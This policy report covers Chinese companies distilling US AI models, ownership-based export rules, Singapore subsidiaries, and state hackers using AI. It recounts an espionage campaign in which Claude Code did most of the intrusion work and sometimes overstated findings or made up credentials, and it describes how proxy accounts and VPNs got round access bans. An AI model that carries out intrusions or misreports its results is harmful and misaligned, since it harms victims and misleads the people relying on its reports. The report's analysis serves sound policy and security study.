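The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026 in NSTM-4, the memorandum by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the capabilities of US models. He promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices. These measures left Lawfare's writers "underwhelmed". Kratsios also argued that companies building on copied models should have little confidence in the "integrity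 and reliability" of the results. Axios quoted this passage in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added two companies, StepFun and Z.AI, to the four that Anthropic had accused. According to the agencies, the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies reached the models through the developers' own services, cloud companies, services that combine many models, and the resellers, which the agencies call "transfer stations".

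The agencies listed which models each company had copied and what it had wanted from them. They said Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The abilities DeepSeek wanted included legal work, creative writing, answering questions and skills for agents. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained by distillation.

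Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, but DeepSeek had released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the two US models would still fall outside the dates they give. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it required no fake account. These errors don't undermine the general accusation, which Anthropic had already supported with more specific evidence, but they give reason for caution about which US model contributed to which Chinese one.

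The agencies wrote in the advisory that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state control. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they do not tell companies to distil American models.

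### China's reply, and how much copying explains

In July, after US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry said that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal basis. It argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after US ones for copying to explain them, that some were already among the best in the world, and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It called the US position a double standard. The translation is from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but also described distillation as common in both countries.

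The flat denial is hard to accept, because some of the evidence comes from Chinese researchers. In an April 2025 paper that Reuters reviewed, a team at Alibaba described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The paper does not show that Alibaba later used fake accounts. Moonshot has separately denied that it built Kimi K3 by distillation and credits its own innovations.

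The ministry's point about timing gives some reason to doubt that a company could copy a whole model. It gives less reason to doubt distillation as developers practise it, because they usually add the teacher model's answers near the end of training and can do so fairly quickly. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day also shows how soon collection can begin.

The ministry's claim that distillation is a normal technique is better supported. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic and the US agencies accept this. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and told US officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitment. The US objects to the use of fake accounts and the breach of terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use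 of their models' output to build competing systems.

The charge of a double standard also has some merit. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and media companies are suing US developers for training on their work without permission. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the accusations as a US justification for a new round of technology controls, prompted by unease about China's progress. Both points are relevant to whether the US government is being fair, but not to whether the copying took place or what it achieved.

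US officials and people close to the Chinese companies disagree about how much distillation has helped those companies. AsiaOne reported in November that, according to a US official familiar with the Chengdu talks, Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The September advisory supports the official's view, calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

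The agencies base that judgement on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company may collect a lot of data and gain little from it. Billions of tokens are also few compared with the trillions used to train a leading model, although distilled data is usually used in the late stages of training, where far less text can have a large effect. Only the companies could run the paired training test that CNAS described.

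Both sides also have something to gain from their answer. Anthropic supports controls on selling advanced chips to China and argues that copying makes those controls look less effective than they are. The Chinese government wants credit for its companies' research.

### Why limits on single accounts catch little

The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts). The campaign attributed to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 (28.8 million across 25,000), or about 26 per account per day over its 45 days. A programmer using Claude for work could easily exceed that daily rate.

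A limit low enough to hinder such a campaign would therefore affect many honest customers. Suppose Anthropic had allowed each account 500 exchanges over the same 45 days. The operators would have needed about 57,600 accounts instead of 25,000, and one reseller had already run 20,000. An ordinary customer who averaged more than 11 requests a day would have reached the limit before the 45 days ended.

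Some accounts were much busier than the average. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from "hundreds" of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 each. The agencies also advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, which suggests that some accounts stood out. A usage limit would catch those accounts but miss much of the traffic.

A developer can detect the campaigns by comparing accounts. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of slight variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing.

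Linking accounts in this way can wrongly flag legitimate users. Three hundred students working on the same assignment might also send similar questions within the same hour, perhaps through accounts that their university pays for. A company testing Claude before buying it may send thousands of repetitive prompts. The reseller's mixing of customers makes real copying campaigns easier to miss, because the suspicious requests make up a smaller share of what each account sends.

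### The defences and the threatened sanctions

Anthropic has built classifiers, which are models trained to separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic, and "behavioural fingerprints", which record the habits of a group of users so that Anthropic can recognise them behind new accounts. It looks in particular for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It has also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudulent users had exploited most. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of an earlier conversation, which makes reasoning harder to extract.

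When operators spread a campaign over several companies, no single developer sees all of it. Anthropic therefore gives other developers, cloud companies and the authorities technical indicators, such as the addresses and patterns it associates with an operator. The US agencies want more of this sharing, but SecureWorld notes that they do not specify who should organise it or what legal protection the participants would have. Competing companies may hesitate to share data about their customers.

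The agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers. A developer could have the model reason in less depth, reach the right answer by a different path, or vary its style. A reader might not notice the change in a single answer, but thousands of altered answers would make poorer training material. The agencies advise against telling the suspected copier, who would otherwise move to another account, but recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change.

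The Next Web objects that every mistake leaves an innocent customer with worse answers and no way of finding out. The method may also become less effective over time, because the agencies report that copiers check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures. It also mainly reduces the value of answers as training data. An engineer trying to learn why a program failed would still benefit from a correct explanation, even one with less reasoning or in an unusual style.

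Technical defences leave the copier free to try again. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that companies face almost no penalty if they succeed. It proposes three stages of sanctions:

- The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List. Exporters would then need a licence to send them US technology, and the department would normally refuse it.
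- The president would create a sanctions programme for the copying of AI models. It could stop US cloud companies from renting the three companies computers for training, and punish the engineers and resellers involved.
- If the copying continued, the government would freeze the companies' US assets and cut them off from US business.

Prosecution would be harder, because US law is unclear on whether a model's answers count as trade secrets when the developer has sold access to them. A charge of unauthorised access might suit the use of fake accounts better, but a US court has little power over people in China. Chinese technology companies could evade sanctions by setting up new subsidiaries, as they have done within weeks of earlier restrictions, and the Chinese government could retaliate by limiting exports of critical minerals.

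In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. But CTB with Zhou Zhou reported that by mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. Freifeld reported that the department had also held off listing DeepSeek on other security grounds to avoid raising tensions with China. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June, and Alibaba is contesting the decision.

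Pressure on Chinese developers increased in November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that stronger blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic and new US rules on access to data centres abroad were delaying models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

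If Chinese progress slows, it will be hard to tell how much it had depended on copying, because the companies are also losing access to chips and Moonshot's estimate covers only computing. Still, the delays suggest that determined developers and governments can make large campaigns harder to run.

### What a weapons programme could take from this

The companies were accused of seeking the US models' abilities in reasoning, programming and tool use, which are also what customers pay for. None of the accusations mentions weapons knowledge. But a student model trained on the US models' answers could become better at writing simulation software or planning long technical tasks, and weapons programmes need a lot of both.

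General skills and dangerous ones are not completely separate. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can partly acquire hazardous skills when it is fine-tuned on answers that another model's safeguards permit. A developer therefore cannot assume that a copy is harmless just because the original refused every dangerous question.

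Other evidence shows military interest more directly. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, examined more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, many by researchers with military ties (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). One paper came from members of a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, who wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified work. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that runs entirely inside military networks.

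Users of a rented model can't count on secrecy, because its owner may be able to read every question. With distillation, a laboratory can ask the US model only about material it is willing to reveal, then put its secret questions to the copy. For example, a weapons designer could give a model trained partly on Claude's answers a real specification that they would never type into Claude.

The other military examples are more modest. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media. Two military institutions used distillation to fit image-recognition models onto drones and other field equipment, where the models could help find targets without a connection to a distant computer. These institutions may not have used a US model, since distillation is also a common way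 to shrink one's own model. None of the papers that Reuters described concerned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were cheap models and are now several generations old. The military researchers needed few examples because their task was narrow. Anthropic's February count of exchanges was roughly 3,000 times the 5,000 answers that the Shanghai team selected from o1. Detection designed to find industrial-scale campaigns may miss a laboratory that wants help with one skill, even if it stops a company that wants to match Claude across many.

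A weapons programme may not need to collect answers from US models itself. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so any government can download the models, including whatever they gained by copying, and adapt them on its own computers. China's armed forces already do something similar. According to Just Security, the Jamestown Foundation has documented dozens of military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts don't show how much of the models' usefulness came from Claude or GPT, and it may have come mostly from the work of DeepSeek's engineers. But once a model's weights are public, better detection by American developers can only affect later models.

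## Sales of US models to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies

Alibaba could use some leading US models without fake accounts. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they were selling access to their models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The US Defense Department has accused all three parent companies of ties to the Chinese military. The sales were nevertheless legal, according to *The Singapore side door*, The Next Web's account of the newspaper's investigation.

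The sellers made these sales openly and could identify the buyers. A government could still order a parent company to query the models through its Singapore subsidiary. Nothing reported about the sales suggests that this happened, and the subsidiaries may have used the models for ordinary business such as programming.

### What the Pentagon's list forbids

The Defense Department publishes a list of companies that it believes work with the Chinese military, known as the 1260H list after the section of the defence law that requires it. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) explains that the list restricts the department's own purchasing, and that private companies doing business with the government must also comply with it. Alibaba is on the list, but a listing is not an export control and does not stop US companies from selling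 to it. Alibaba calls its listing "arbitrary and capricious" and has asked a US court to remove it.

US export controls apply mainly to named companies and named places. Mainland China is a restricted destination and Singapore is not, so a subsidiary registered in Singapore can sign contracts that its parent in Hangzhou or Shenzhen cannot. The Next Web reported that the rules blocked direct access to a few of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The rules did not bar Chinese-owned companies from advanced AI in general. The Commerce Department had already lifted its June restrictions on the two Anthropic models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

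### Subsidiaries, front companies and resellers

An open subsidiary buys in its own name, and anyone who looks it up can usually find its parent company. A front company also buys in its own name, but its registered owners conceal the real customer. With a reseller, the developer may know who owns the business but not who is using the model.

An ordinary subsidiary can also do a reseller's job for its own group's staff, as Ant Financial's Singapore entity did. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies, but employees of Ant, the Chinese payments group, had corporate Claude accounts. They used the accounts through an internal network connected to the Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, a digest of another Financial Times investigation.

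ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions instead of using a company account. The engineers used Claude through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. To Anthropic, they would have looked like individual customers with no common employer. Other companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). These practices broke Anthropic's terms of service but reportedly no US or Chinese law.

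The risk in Ant's arrangement also applies to OpenAI and Google. A contract with a Singapore subsidiary gives access to anyone the subsidiary connects to its network. To serve the Singapore office but not the headquarters, a developer has to check where each request originates as well as who signed the contract.

### Three developers, three rules

OpenAI blocks direct use from mainland China and Hong Kong, but it accepts some Chinese-owned customers in places where it thinks its protections will hold and it can monitor their use. It told the Financial Times that nationality alone should not determine whether a customer gets access.

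OpenAI's experience with Alibaba gives some support to both sides of the argument about this policy. In June, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and reported the activity to the US government. It disclosed the suspension after the newspaper contacted it in July, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. OpenAI knew whom to cut off because the customers were affiliated with a known company, whereas Anthropic, which bans Alibaba, had to work out who was behind the fake accounts. But monitoring an approved customer did not prevent the suspected copying, and suspending the users could not recover the answers they already had.

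Google offers its AI services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* adds that Google considers geographical restrictions insufficient because sophisticated users can get around them. That is a fair objection to blocking a territory, but it does not explain why Google should sell to a company that does not hide its Chinese parent.

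In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations from using its models if their ownership subjects them to control from places where it does not sell those models, wherever the organisations operate. The ban expressly includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such places. It applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reported that Anthropic put the effect on its revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

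Anthropic's formal ban did not keep Ant out, and Anthropic has since tightened enforcement. By July 2026 it was checking details such as the time zone set on a user's computer and closing accounts that relayed other people's requests. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* mentions reports that Anthropic also asks the holders of suspicious accounts for government identity documents. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including identity checks.

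The time-zone check is weak here because Singapore and China keep the same time, so Anthropic cannot use a computer's clock to tell which country the computer is in. The zone's name might reveal this if the user has left it set to Shanghai, but anyone can change that setting in a few seconds.

### How to count ownership

A majority-ownership rule needs a method for handling chains of companies. Suppose a listed parent owns 60% of company A, and A owns 60% of company B. One method checks for a majority at each link. The parent has a majority of A, and A has a majority of B, so both companies are restricted. Another method multiplies the shares along the chain. This gives the parent 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36% of B, which is less than half, so B is not restricted.

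For access to an AI model, control matters more than profit, and the link-by-link test comes closer to measuring control. A parent that owns 60% of A can normally choose A's directors, who can then choose B's. Multiplying the stakes shows roughly how much of B's profit belongs to the parent. With four 60% links, that share would fall to about 13%, but the parent could still control the last company.

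Regulators must also decide whether to add owners' stakes together. If two listed parents each own 30% of a company, neither has a majority, but together they have 60%. Adding their stakes makes little sense if they are rivals who would never cooperate, but more if the concern is a government that can give orders to both.

| Structure | Majority at each link, listed owners added together | Shares multiplied, each parent counted alone |
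|---|---|---|
| A listed parent owns 60% of A, and A owns 60% of B | Catches B | Misses B (36%) |
| Two listed parents each own 30% of C | Catches C (60%) | Misses C (30% each) |
| A listed parent owns 40% of D and 40% of E, and D owns the other 60% of E | Misses E (only the direct 40% counts) | Catches E (40% + 24% = 64%) |
| A listed parent owns 49% of F, and friendly investors own the rest | Misses F | Misses F |

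The third structure shows that the link-by-link test is not always the stricter of the two. The parent is entitled to 64% of E's profit, but the test does not count what it owns through D because it has no majority in D. The fourth structure is the easiest to arrange. A parent that owns 51% of a subsidiary can sell 2% of it, keep its influence, and fall below the threshold.

Anthropic's 50% clause does not specify how to calculate ownership. The phrase "directly or indirectly" fits either way of handling a chain, and the plural "companies" suggests, but does not settle, that Anthropic adds owners' stakes together. The wider wording about control allows Anthropic to refuse company F, but it also makes it harder for customers to know in advance whether they qualify.

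### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule uses the link-by-link method, but it is not in force. The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the rule on 30 September 2025. It extends export restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own a stake of 50% or more, "individually or in aggregate". BIS modelled it on a rule the Treasury has long used for economic sanctions, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

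Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*, a guide from a company that sells ownership data, gives an example in which one listed company owns 35% of a business and another owns 15%. The business counts as restricted because the two stakes add up to 50%. If the business owns 50% of a fourth company, that company is restricted too, even though the two listed companies indirectly own only 25% of it.

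The rule covers a listed company's subsidiaries but not its parent, and it depends on ownership, not control. A large minority stake is a "red flag" that calls for further checks. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how much, and if it cannot verify the figure, it must get a licence before going ahead.

BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, less than six weeks after issuing it, as part of a trade agreement with China. The suspension applies to every country. It was due to end in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it to 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China.

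Until the suspension ends, BIS applies an older standard. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that under this standard, a listing covers the named company and any part of it that is not legally distinct, such as a branch. The restrictions on a listed company therefore apply to its Singapore branch but not to a separately incorporated Singapore subsidiary, even one it wholly owns.

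The July sales would have been legal even if the Affiliates Rule had not been suspended. The rule counts owners on the Entity List, on a separate list of military end users, and on certain sanctions lists, but it does not count owners on the Pentagon's 1260H list, where the three parents appear. To restrict such sales under the rule, the government would have to add the parents to a list the rule uses, or add 1260H to the rule. It would also have to treat access to a hosted model as an export, which is a separate legal question.

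### Chips now face a stricter test than models

In November 2026 BIS adopted an ownership test for computing power that covers Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on the 19th. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The parent does not have to be on any list.

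Small customers do not trigger the rule, because BIS set a threshold of 12 million on its own scale of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Operators must combine the capacity of linked data centres. A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

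The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as controlling remote access to advanced chips and servers. A Singapore subsidiary of Tencent that rents a large cluster of US chips clearly falls within that purpose. The new test does not obviously cover a subsidiary that only sends questions to OpenAI's model. The US government therefore checks the ultimate parent of a company that wants to train its own model, but the same company may be able to subscribe to a finished American one. If the chip rule works, Chinese companies will have more reason to subscribe to American models.

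The same rule removed the export classification that the Biden administration had created for model weights in January 2025. The classification was part of a wider scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce.

### The argument for looking through the subsidiary

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in. This is roughly the approach BIS has taken to chips. In The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), he complains that the White House talks about outperforming China in AI but does not use export controls, which he considers the most effective way to do that.

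His proposal would restrict sales based on both who the customer is and how advanced the model is. A Singapore subsidiary could presumably still buy an older or weaker system to answer customers' emails, so the rule would burden ordinary businesses less than Anthropic's ban, which covers every Claude model. Somebody would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and revise that decision every few months. A model just below the cutoff might also be good enough for the software and routine engineering that make up much of a weapons programme's work.

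The Atlantic Council draws a similar conclusion from the history of spyware. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to control exports of spyware, but some governments never joined and others enforced the agreement loosely. The council's Mythical Beasts project, which mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, found that sellers set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid one country's restrictions. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. Founders and employees also moved to new companies when the old ones attracted attention.

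The council therefore proposes requiring resellers and business customers to disclose their beneficial owners (the people or bodies that ultimately own or control them) all the way down the chain. It suggests expanding the Affiliates Rule as a start. Regulators would also track the officers and controlling owners of restricted companies, so that a company would not be treated as having a clean record just because its name is new. The council also proposes extending the screening of US investment abroad to offensive AI and involving allied governments.

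The comparison with spyware is imperfect because the spyware companies that moved were sellers, which had to find staff and customers in a new country. In the AI case the buyer moves, and it may need little more than a registered company and a way to pay, so evasion should be easier. But a few large companies sell the most capable US models, and the US government can inspect and fine them. No government had that advantage over the spyware trade. A duty on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to know who owns their customers would be easier to enforce than a duty on thousands of buyers.

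Tracing resellers would have been the council's most useful measure against the fake-account campaigns, which were traced only as far as whoever controlled the accounts. It would have made no difference to the July sales, because the sellers already knew who the parent companies were and lacked only a legal reason to refuse them.

### What an ownership rule costs and what it misses

Companies have ordinary reasons to be in Singapore. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) quotes an executive at the Israeli data company Bright Data who says that all the AI companies he works with, whether Chinese, Korean or Japanese, use the city as a hub. He adds that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave China without telling the government, so those companies need an office and local staff abroad to do business at all. OpenAI and Google DeepMind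 have also opened laboratories in Singapore.

An ownership rule would mostly exclude companies that are doing nothing suspicious. The same clause that shuts out a military contractor also stops a Singapore freight company with a 51% Chinese owner from using Claude for its invoices. OpenAI's approach would not exclude the freight company, but it requires trusting OpenAI's monitoring.

Anthropic answers that the owner's intentions don't matter if the owner's government can give it orders. The case of Manus, an AI company founded in China, supports this. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion that December. In April 2026, the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale. A lawyer quoted by Ang said that regulators "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure" to where the technology came from.

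But the Manus case also exposes a gap in ownership tests. According to Ang, Beijing had a hold over the company because it still had a presence in China. A business with mostly Singaporean or American shareholders would pass a majority-ownership test even if it employed engineers in Shanghai whom the Chinese government could pressure. Anthropic's clause about control is broader, but it also refers to "ownership structures". A developer worried about legal compulsion would need to ask where a customer's staff and offices are as well as who owns its shares.

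Any such rule depends on ownership information that may not exist. BIS warned of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions". Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* reports that the Affiliates Rule took effect with almost no notice and caused difficulties for businesses without ready access to ownership records. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reported that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in the week it announced its ban. Anthropic could feasibly check the name on each contract, but tracing every shareholder through several countries, and repeating the work whenever shares change hands, would cost far more than many of those accounts bring in.

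Better records would help least against the kind of buyer a weapons programme is most likely to use. Suppose a laboratory pays a Singaporean businessman to register a trading company with himself as the only shareholder. He signs up for a model and forwards the laboratory's questions to it. The listed parent's share is zero under every method in the table, because the company has no parent on paper. Tracking people connected with restricted companies would catch him only if he had worked for one.

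US law already covers part of this. BIS advises that a company would probably violate export controls by acting as a front for a listed entity in transactions the entity could not make itself. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule does not change that. But the developer needs some reason to suspect the arrangement, and this customer has given it none. The evidence is in the laboratory's payments, which the businessman's bank may see but the developer does not.

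## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude accounts

A developer may notice what a customer is doing even if it can't tell who the customer is. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected someone using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. If the attribution is right, a state's hackers got the help they wanted from a leading model through accounts, without stealing its weights.

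### What the operators did with Claude

The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They connected Claude Code to security-testing tools, most of which anyone can download. The operators chose the targets, and Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

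Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and analyse a database, and the operator needed five to 20 minutes.

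Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic eventually noticed the operators because of their sustained activity. At the peak, Claude was handling several operations per second, far faster than a person could type. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them, and alerted the authorities and affected organisations. It did not publish a start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the operators had worked before it noticed them. Closing the accounts may not have ended the intrusions, because the group had apparently given other teams its access to some victims' networks.

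### Doubts about the attribution and the autonomy

Critics complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Security companies that expose a hacking group usually publish technical indicators, such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same intruders. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002 and did not explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state. Any further details it may have given the authorities would not help others judge the attribution.

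Anthropic partly met this complaint in its September 2026 threat report, at least for newer cases. It published indicators for several groups and noted that Microsoft had independently described a hotel wifi attack used by the Russian-speaking group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard. It called the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than its original wording, though it uses the same phrase for other groups. The complaint has persisted, with The National (2026) quoting a social media user who objected that Anthropic was again making statements that "cannot be verified".

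The attribution is plausible, but the public has only Anthropic's word for it. If the operators were criminals or freelancers, the campaign would not be an example of a state renting a model, but it would still show that a state could do the same, since the operators needed little more than accounts, common tools and software to connect them.

Anthropic based the 80% to 90% figure on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. It also noticed that the operators fed in far more data than Claude wrote back, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen files and not just explaining things to a person. This is good evidence that software was sending most of the requests, but weaker evidence about who did the difficult part, because a count of tasks can give a routine scan as much weight as the choice of target. Some checking of Claude's results may also have happened outside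 Claude, where Anthropic could not measure it.

Google has since found other hackers working in a similar way. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, describes a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose between tools and checked for weaknesses with little supervision. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish with no human involved. Google did not name a state or a group. Anthropic had said at the time of the 2025 campaign that people approved each major step, so that campaign was only partly automated.

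The system Google found combined leading models with models the attackers ran themselves, so closing accounts would have stopped only part of it.

### State users in the 2026 threat reports

Most of what Google has published about state users concerns hacking. In February CyberScoop reported that state-backed groups mostly used Google's Gemini as one tool among many, and that a North Korean group consulted it "multiple days a week" for technical support. By May another North Korean group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relays that hide an attack's origin. But Google also found that malicious users, like everyone else, most often use models for research and troubleshooting.

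OpenAI's published cases are more often about propaganda and policing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT refused. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) disclosed that the company had banned two clusters of accounts, probably from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers its August ban of accounts originating in Russia that were promoting a self-described expert community based in Israel.

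Anthropic's September report describes a wider range of government work. Two units associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies built surveillance tools with Claude. Another user linked to Iran compiled targeting recommendations against US naval forces from public data. A user whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. In Mali, a consultant probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further design work but did not affect the finished product.

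None of the OpenAI or Google cases above involves chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's five biological cases come closest, but it is unclear whether anyone in them was working on a weapon. Two of the five involve toxins, which the biological and chemical weapons treaties both cover, so they are also the closest to a chemical case. Anthropic sorted the misuse it found into seven areas, which include biology and conventional weapons but not chemical or nuclear weapons. The company wrote that it knew of no private company that had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform to develop biological weapons.

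We can conclude little from this absence. Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its selection as the most notable and novel activity it found. A government investigating a nuclear case might also ask the company to keep quiet about it. Companies can only report what they have looked for and recognised. Anthropic presented conventional weapons as a new category in September 2026 and described six cases, so its earlier silence had not meant that nobody was designing missiles with Claude.

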